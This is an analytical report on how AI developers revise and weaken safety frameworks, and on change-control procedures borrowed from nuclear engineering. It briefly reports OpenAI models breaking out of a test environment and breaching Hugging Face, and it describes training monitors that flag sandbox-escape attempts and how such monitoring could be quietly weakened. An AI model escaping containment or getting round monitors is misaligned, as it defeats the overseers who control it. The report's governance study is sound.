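# Change control and contractual limits on weakening safety requirements in AI development programmes

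## What a safety requirement is and how it can be weakened

A company that trains a large AI model normally works under safety requirements, which are stated conditions that the work must meet, such as a test, a safeguard, a level of security for the model's files or a rule on when to stop. Some come from laws or from contracts with customers, including governments, but the developer sets most of them itself. Whoever set a requirement may later want to relax it. Change control is one defence against doing so carelessly or quietly. It allows a requirement to change only after the change has been proposed, assessed and approved by an authorised person or body, and the decision has been recorded. The practice comes from engineering fields such as nuclear power and spaceflight. Contract clauses are another defence because they give a second party a say in whether the requirement changes.

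### The stages of a training programme

A training programme is all the work of building a model, from pre-training through later training stages and testing to the developer's internal use of it before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers gather and clean text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, before training starts. A safety requirement at this stage might be that developers filter out material containing dangerous knowledge.

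Pre-training comes next. The developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a typical requirement at this stage concerns theft. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked on limiting how fast data can leave its systems, and Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, attributes this work to the company's own written security standard.

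Post-training refines the model, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. A developer can require that the model stay in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from other systems, throughout this stage. Formal testing for dangerous capabilities follows post-training or overlaps with it. A requirement for the testing stage might forbid wider use until the developer has measured whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer's staff then use the model internally before it is available to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists sandboxes among the company's measures for the research stage, and close monitoring of the model's behaviour among those for internal use.

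### Safety frameworks

Developers gather many such requirements into a safety framework, a published document stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The core of these frameworks is a conditional promise. As Anthropic (2026) explains in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company was to introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a set level of capability, for example in biology that could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

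Most of these documents were voluntary at first. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026). Laws in the European Union and California now refer to frameworks, but Bengio and colleagues found early in 2026 that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats developers' voluntary commitments as the governance actually operating for the most capable systems. It also rates them the weakest in institutional design of the six arrangements it compares, though the ratings are a single analyst's.

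Safety requirements are often worded loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as large as pausing development. It also found it unclear who makes the final decision. A developer can relax a requirement worded this way without changing its text. The paper argues that one benefit of an explicit limit on acceptable risk is that any later loosening would be visible.

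### Four routes to weakening

A change weakens a safety requirement if it narrows, lowers, delays or removes the requirement or makes it optional. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and counted a change as material, meaning that it alters what a commitment requires, if it affected any of six things: the scope, the threshold, the responsible actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer discloses, or the consequence that follows. Changing "will" to "may" is therefore material, unlike a purely stylistic edit. If an edit tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu counts it as a weakening, a cautious rule that a developer might well contest.

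A developer can also get out from under a requirement without editing anything. Four routes are worth telling apart:

- Rewriting the requirement. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates research and development once carried a figure, a doubling of 2020–2024 rates, and Zhu found that the later version has only "historical rates" and no number.
- Granting a waiver, which is permission to depart from a requirement in a particular case while the requirement stays on the books. Karnofsky describes Anthropic deciding on customers' requests for exemption from its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous content.
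- Reinterpreting its terms. OpenAI held in February 2026 that its framework did not require certain safeguards for a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on a reading that a watchdog group disputed, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.
- Ceasing to meet it without saying so. After OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, critics questioned whether OpenAI had properly put in place the safeguards that its framework requires for heavy internal use, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*.

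The July example is an allegation. OpenAI had disputed an earlier version of it, and responded to the new questions by promising a technical report after it finished reviewing the breach. A waiver may be sensible, since a filter that blocks weapons research can also block work at a vaccine laboratory.

Reinterpreting a requirement is harder to detect than rewriting it because there is no second text to compare, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. OpenAI had classed the model as High risk for cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. OpenAI argued that these safeguards apply only when the cyber risk comes "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it said the model had not shown. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and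 explained its reading in the safety report that accompanied the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, backed by the judgement of its own experts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) meanwhile advertised the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". That is a weaker claim than long-range autonomy, but the difference is small, and OpenAI itself decided where one ended and the other began. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the company had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. OpenAI denied any violation.

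### Who can weaken a requirement, and what they gain

The developer has the easiest access to all four routes, because it writes the framework, runs the tests and decides what the results mean. Weakening a requirement can save it time, since a safeguard that is not ready can hold up a release. It can also save money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20% in computing overhead, a large expense when developing a leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer may also want to protect its competitive position. Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to install safeguards while rivals did not, it would fall behind, and less responsible companies could take the lead.

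A government customer can press for looser contract terms, as the Pentagon has in disputes with AI developers, although it cannot edit a developer's framework. Looser terms could let it use the model in ways the limits exclude, or gain a capability before a rival state does. A regulator hoping to keep investment and national advantage can postpone a legal requirement, narrow it through guidance or decline to enforce it. Anthropic says American policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, with little progress on safety at the federal level.

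The developer and customer can also agree to weaken a requirement, and this is in some ways the hardest kind of weakening to stop. If both would rather meet a delivery date than wait for a test, they can agree to amend the contract. The developer gets paid on schedule and the customer gets the system, but people outside the contract bear part of the added risk and ordinarily have no right to object.

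### The commitment problem

A developer gives up almost nothing when it pledges to stop at a level of danger that no current model is near. When Anthropic wrote its first framework, in September 2023, language models were by its own description "essentially chat interfaces", and it left the safeguards for much more capable systems largely undefined. Such a pledge becomes harder to keep when a model gets close to the dangerous level, because by then the developer has paid for the training run and its competitors are at the same point or just behind. The developer can usually rewrite the pledge instead.

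OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that eleven days later the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates back to 2023.

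The timing of the rewrite does not mean that it weakened the requirements. OpenAI was adding protections in the same weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes its work on monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. A text drafted before such models existed may well need replacing. But OpenAI was rewriting its own commitment, and its internal reviewers could not have stopped it, because the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, reviews safeguards and makes recommendations, while OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

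The same pressure affects measurement. Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026. He writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the old version's upper thresholds could have been "extremely damaging to the company", because the policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, and he has an interest in showing that the old rules worked badly. Even so, the admission is against the company's interest, and it suggests that raising the penalty for crossing a threshold achieves less than hoped if the people who would face the penalty also decide whether the model has crossed it.

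Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, because he began pushing for the revision in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. He also recalls colleagues resisting changes to the classifiers because the company would have to explain them in its next public report. These restraints are real, but they depend on who works at the company and how much they care, and a less scrupulous management could dispense with both.

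### The case for allowing change

Anthropic's revision removed its commitment to pause. Karnofsky defends that decision, but his general argument for change does not depend on it. He argues that an early commitment helps only if its drafters foresaw the situation well enough, and that otherwise it makes the right action harder. He thinks Anthropic's emphasis on protecting model weights may have drawn effort away from duller improvements that would have guarded against many more kinds of attack. He also worries that staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

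Tests go out of date. Anthropic reports that its models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A requirement to use the original tests would have kept the developer running them after they had stopped providing much information about the risk.

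Other requirements may be out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cites the judgement of RAND, an American research organisation, that the most demanding level of protection against theft is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the loss of the pause commitment, but came to think that honesty about such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow.

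These arguments are serious, and some of the most detailed come from the people the old rules constrained. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the revision, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". Both accounts can be true of the same edit, because an outdated rule is usually also inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

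Karnofsky offers a standard that most critics could accept: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". The standard does not specify who judges the reasons, or on what evidence, when the party proposing a change would benefit from it. Designers of these controls need a way to let safety requirements improve while making them hard to weaken.

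## How developers have revised their published safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are the easiest place to look for weakening, because developers publish them and anyone can compare versions. In September 2026, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, did this for the twelve developers with public frameworks. Only seven had issued more than one labelled version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. These seven had made nineteen revisions in total, and Zhu traced twelve of them commitment by commitment. For five of the remaining revisions, Anthropic had published a redline, which marks every difference between two versions.

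### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer takes on a practice, whether it says "must" or only "may". Zhu matched commitments between successive versions and classified each as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. The twelve comparisons produced 710 entries.

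Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Zhu counts one large change by Meta as announced, because Meta stated in its 2026 changelog that the measure for models at the High threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to promise in its framework a discussion of possible improvements every six months and now promises one at least every twelve. Zhu counts this as partially announced, because Microsoft described the change in its changelog only as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which gives the subject but not the direction.

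A change is silent if the developer leaves it out of its account of the revisions. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The second framework has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI does not mention the difference in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

### The silent revision rate

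The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's account. It has a strict form, which treats partially announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which does not. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

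Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left 118 silent. The pooled rates are therefore:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Zhu gives 95% confidence intervals of 59–69% and 26–35%. In about a third of cases, the developer named the kind of commitment that had changed but gave no further details.

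Zhu excluded the remaining four revisions, all xAI's, because xAI published no account of them to compare with the changes. Counting all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent would raise the pooled strict rate to about 71%. The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text, since changelogs tend to describe changes by theme. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

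The table gives Zhu's counts for each revision. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or relocated.

| Revision | Form of account | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | itemised | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | narrative | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | itemised | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
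| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | narrative | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | itemised | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | itemised | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | itemised | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | narrative | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | none | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
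| xAI, August to December 2025 | none | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | none | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

The strict rate of unidentified changes tended to fall as accounts contained more separate items (rank correlation −0.58), but was only weakly related to their word count (−0.24). With only eight cases, these figures cannot establish much. Narrative posts left 70% of changes unidentified and itemised changelogs 61%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law on framework changes took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it.

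A redline marks every change almost by definition. Zhu separately checked the redline for Anthropic's version 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. The prose accounts that Anthropic published alongside it did not identify two of them. Readers of a redline must still work out which edits matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the requirements, and Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline also does not prevent weakening. Anthropic published one for version 2.2, which narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security standard had to protect against. That version took effect in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards.

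Developers have made some edits without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way, mostly to fix typography or links. But in March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models its framework covers, and changed the trigger for refusing to release a model.

### Which way the changes run

Zhu counted 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Weakenings were the majority in nine of the twelve revisions. Excluding any single developer leaves the share between 67% and 78%. Excluding the mixed changes, which Zhu counts as weakenings, lowers it to 70%.

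A larger qualification is that the 75% covers only changes to existing commitments and excludes the 173 that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. That calculation overstates the strengthening, because a new sentence saying that the developer "may" do something also counts as an addition.

Developers were also less likely to make clear that a change was a weakening than that it was a strengthening. On the strict reading, they left 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) unidentified, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account, although several of these contained only a handful of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers mentioned weakenings about as often as strengthenings.

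Zhu considers two explanations for the gap. One is that organisations describe what they add more readily than what they loosen, which Zhu thinks better fits the gap's direction. The other draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in which specialisation kept any part of the organisation from seeing how far its departures from the rules had added up. By analogy, people writing a changelog would record what they set out to change and overlook the rest. That would produce gaps but would not explain why they favour the company. The evidence for the gap is modest, since it exists only among vaguely worded mentions. Zhu infers no intent to conceal, noting that changelog writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

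The coding should be treated with some caution. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies studied. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Three fresh runs of the model differed from the results on 249 entries. Zhu re-examined those entries, and further instances of the model recoded them without access to the earlier answers. Two other Claude models coded a separate sample of 50 entries. No human coded anything independently of Zhu, who also wrote the codebook and settled disagreements.

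The models agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. The two models that coded the sample reached a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The rechecking cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore fairly stable, but the lenient rate depends heavily on where a coder draws the line between a vague mention and none. No comparable count exists for other regulated standards, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

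### How xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs

In an earlier comparison, Stelling and colleagues also concluded that some commitments had apparently weakened "without clear justification" when xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the study. Zhu drew some of the examples used to anchor the coding from this comparison and checked them against the original documents.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, dropped the doubling figure from the threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. The previous version also listed what monitoring after release would draw on, while the new one refers only to "post-market monitoring". A safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming"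 (testing by people who try to make the system fail) in the previous version, but "may be updated if deemed necessary" in the new one. The new version also replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

In August 2025 xAI replaced its commitment to have outsiders red-team its safeguards. In June 2026 it also removed a numerical threshold, a change that came too late for Stelling and colleagues but falls within Zhu's study. Its earlier framework had required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie, before xAI would deploy it. The later framework refers to acceptance criteria for each risk with a margin of security, but gives no figure.

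Both companies also strengthened commitments, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened. But the removal of numerical thresholds matters more than that count suggests, because a company can later reinterpret a threshold of "historical rates" without editing the framework.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's first framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this to a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if the required safeguards were not ready, which Zhu lists among the silent weakenings. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 ended the commitment to pause, and no other revision in Zhu's study contained more material changes.

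Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by promising not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also committed Anthropic to monitoring a model's capabilities during pre-training and comparing them with those of the model that required the stricter security standard. If the new model matched or exceeded that model's capabilities, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that it was sufficient.

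Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and begins with the recommendations for the industry. The promise to delay development now applies only when Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete model weights in some circumstances and a rule requiring a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training.

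In their place, Anthropic promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and will grade itself against. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months, which set out what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require such a review.

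Anthropic revised its policy mainly because the plan behind the original had only partly worked. The risk of missing a launch had pushed its staff to build better safeguards, and other developers had adopted similar frameworks. But Anthropic had also expected that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and this mostly did not happen. Its test results were too ambiguous to make a strong case to others, and it doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic says it could have made compliance easy by defining those safeguards loosely, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy. Semafor reported that an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

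These reasons are stronger for some commitments than for others. Anthropic says it met the stricter security and deployment standard alone and at reasonable cost, so it cannot have dropped the pre-training pause tied to that standard because the standard was impossible to meet. Once it had met the standard, it may have had little further use for the pause. The main dispute is over the more demanding levels, where the company gave up a general promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

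Reviewers convened by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, advised Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments and restore credibility" (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). They describe such changes as moving the goalposts and argue that they have undermined frameworks across the industry. Anthropic questions what one company's pause would achieve while others carry on, whereas the reviewers' concern is what any company's promise is worth if it lapses once rivals fail to match it. A pause by Anthropic would have provided evidence on both questions, but no company had carried out a pause under its framework when Anthropic rewrote its policy.

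Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, went further, saying that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The text of Anthropic's policy does not support a claim that strong, because it removes an obligation to stop but still allows the company to stop.

Of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted in this revision, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 added one. Fifty-eight counted as silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient reading. Anthropic explained the end of the pause at length, so that change was not counted as silent. Its account of the revision was the longest of the eight, at over 14,000 words by Zhu's count, but had only three separate items. The account did not mention that Anthropic had stopped promising to keep a list of capabilities that might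 need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document.

### Anthropic's later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, each time with a redline. In April 2026, it used version 3.1 to clarify the threshold for AI that speeds up research and to state that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic described these as minor updates, but Zhu found that the same version weakened four commitments and added one. Later that month, version 3.2 strengthened outside scrutiny by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

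Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, effective on 8 July 2026, is the latest on Anthropic's policy page and revised the research threshold again. Anthropic's summary says that both revisions were meant "to better track the threat model of concern", which does not show whether the thresholds were raised or lowered. The summary is much clearer about another change in version 3.4, which narrowed a duty to share information within the company. Anthropic used to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance and must now share them with at least 200 employees. The same version requires public reports to show where Anthropic has redacted material, which helps readers.

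None of the four summaries mentions restoring the pause, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### The July 2026 safety index

In July 2026 NPR Illinois carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), an interview with a technology reporter from Axios. The study was the Future of Life Institute's index, which grades companies' safety practices as a whole and does not compare texts line by line.

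The Future of Life Institute's summary of results reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain red lines. The results come from seven reviewers, who graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. The reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

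Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose Nathan Calvin criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral, which did not, complained that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and leave safety controls to the customer. These are good reasons to treat the grades as informed opinion. The finding on pause pledges is firmer, because anyone can check it against the published frameworks, at least for Anthropic and Meta. WBUR's description of companies that have "quietly backed away" fits these two cases poorly, since both announced the change.

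### Changes on paper and changes in practice

Comparing frameworks cannot show whether a company's staff follow them, which Stelling and colleagues list among the limits of their scores. In a review published in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Readers could not have learned this from the framework's text. The text does show that Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, which on paper weakens the requirement. Anthropic says the longer interval avoids rushed and lower-quality testing, but confirming this would require examining the tests themselves.

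A developer can also do more than its framework requires. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised a sabotage risk report for each later model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had concluded that the model did not cross the threshold at which its policy required a case addressing that risk. A count of changes to Anthropic's framework would not include this promise, because the company made it at a product launch.

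A count of weakenings also gives every change the same weight. Zhu's data count Microsoft's longer gap between discussions and the end of Anthropic's pre-training pause as one weakening each. A company with a poor framework can avoid weakening it by never revising it. Stelling and colleagues gave their lowest score, 8%, to Cohere, which has published only one version and so has no weakenings to count. They gave their highest score, 34%, to Anthropic, which has revised its policy more often than any other company.

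Comparing versions of a framework is most useful for establishing what a developer had promised at a given date. An auditor who reads only the current version will not notice unannounced changes, and so will not know to ask about them. For example, Anthropic's version 2.2 described plans for security audits that included periodic tests by well-known outside experts. The compliance document that now covers the subject says that controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Anthropic may be running the audits it planned or much lighter ones, and an outsider would need to see the audit records to find out.

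## How a change-control procedure works

Comparing published versions reveals a weakening only after the developer has made it. Change control acts earlier, because the old requirement stays in force until someone with authority approves the new one. Engineering organisations differ in the details, but a full procedure has seven steps. The organisation fixes a baseline, the approved and dated version of its requirements. A team that wants a change files a request, a reviewer classifies it, safety staff assess the effect of the change, and an authorised person or body decides whether to approve it. Someone records the decision, and someone else later verifies that the change works as promised.

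### An invented example

Suppose a developer trains a model by having it attempt tasks in a sandbox. A separate AI system, the monitor, reads the log of every attempt, or episode, and flags harmful actions, such as trying to break out of the sandbox. It catches 90% of the harmful actions in the logs it reads. Monitoring every episode adds 20% to the computing required, about the same overhead as the monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026. The team proposes to monitor a random 20% of episodes instead, which would cut the extra computing to about 4%. Apart from OpenAI's figure, the example is fictional.

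### Fixing the baseline

Identifying a change requires a fixed text to compare it with, called the baseline. The baseline contains the requirements, the reason for each one and the method of checking it. A record-keeper outside the team that must meet the requirements gives the baseline a date and a version number, and an authorised manager approves it.

The reasons for a safety requirement are easy to neglect, but a reviewer who does not know them cannot judge what the developer would lose by relaxing the requirement. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), project teams must justify their safety requirements in the safety case and keep records linking each hazard to the requirements that address it. The ministry warns that the original purpose of a prescriptive standard can be hidden or may no longer apply.

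An AI developer's baseline also has to cover more than the requirements document. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), by a working group of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, recommends controlling changes to data, algorithm development, third-party code and AI tools, as well as to hardware and ordinary software. The aim is to make each of them traceable to its function in the safety specification.

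The model itself cannot serve as the baseline, because training changes it continuously. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard considered the related problem of systems that keep learning while in use. Anyone vouching for such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is likely to be infeasible in most cases. A training programme can still fix the conditions under which the model changes.

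In the example, the baseline entry reads "the monitor reviews every episode". It also gives the monitor's version, the score at which it raises an alert, and the tests behind the 90% figure. It states the purpose as a target: if three episodes in a training run contain a harmful action, the developer should have at least a 99% chance of catching one of them.

A team can defeat this step by leaving things out of the baseline. If the baseline omits the alert score, the team can raise the score until the monitor flags almost nothing, and still truthfully report that it reviews every episode. A developer can also edit a text and keep its old label. Zhu guarded against this by storing a hash of each framework, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits the file. Old versions can also disappear. Zhu could not retrieve three known framework versions. Anthropic's separate compliance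 document has a changelog describing four versions, but the three earlier texts are no longer on the portal that hosts it, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

### Filing the request

The team that wants a change writes a request that gives the current wording, the proposed wording, the reason, the start date and any other change that depends on this one. Each request has a number so that reviewers can track it.

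Vague wording is the usual way to get a large change past a reviewer. "Optimise monitoring throughput" and "monitor a random 20% of episodes instead of all of them" could describe the same edit, but only the second shows what the developer would stop doing. Reviewers can address this by sending back any request that lacks the old and new wording side by side. A team can also split one large change into several that each look too small to matter, or treat the change as routine and never file a request. Unfiled changes can be found only by checking what the team is actually running.

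In the example, the team properly files a request to replace "every episode" with "a random 20% of episodes", starting with the next training run. It gives computing cost as the reason.

### Classifying the change: the nuclear screening rule

Classification determines how much scrutiny a request gets, so a team in a hurry has a lot to gain from a favourable label. US nuclear regulation has a detailed rule for this step. Section 50.59 of the federal regulations on nuclear energy (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) lets a plant operator make some changes on its own authority and requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve the others. The baseline is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the analyses that show its equipment will do its job.

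The rule's definition of a change includes any addition, modification or removal that affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how operators control it, or an evaluation showing that it will work. Altering such an evaluation therefore falls under the rule even if the equipment stays the same.

The operator may go ahead without the NRC only if the change requires no amendment to the technical specifications in its licence and meets none of eight criteria. A change meets one of the criteria if it would:

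1. make an accident that the safety report already evaluates more frequent, by more than a minimal amount;
2. make equipment important to safety more likely to malfunction, by more than a minimal amount;
3. make the consequences of an evaluated accident worse, by more than a minimal amount;
4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction worse, by more than a minimal amount;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from those in the report;
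6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that keep radioactive material in, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
8. depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to establish the plant's design or its safety.

Meeting one criterion is enough to require approval. An operator cannot offset a new type of accident by making an old type less likely.

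The phrase "more than minimal" allows slight increases in risk. If the regulation allowed no increase at all, operators would have to send far more changes to the regulator, most of them trivial. But the regulation gives no figure for "minimal", so operators rely heavily on engineering judgement. Under NRC guidance, the operator first determines whether the rule applies, then screens the change, and then evaluates it if necessary.

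If the change meets none of the criteria, the operator can make it immediately, but must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change needed no approval and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. If the change meets any of the criteria, the operator must either obtain a licence amendment from the NRC before making it, redesign it, or drop it.

The operator classifies its own changes, and the NRC may not learn of a change for up to two years. The written evaluation is the main safeguard against abuse, because an inspector can later check the reasoning. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the commission developed the current criteria because operators had applied the previous ones inconsistently.

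The criterion on methods of analysis is particularly relevant to AI, where developers often replace their tests. An operator may alter part of a method without approval only if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", meaning that they make the plant look no more than negligibly safer than before. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has already approved that method for the intended use.

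In 1997, NRC staff added a further condition that an operator comparing the existing plant with the changed plant must analyse both with the same valid method. Without a similar rule, an AI developer that relaxed a safeguard and replaced its test at the same time could report that nothing had got worse.

### The proposal to loosen the nuclear rule

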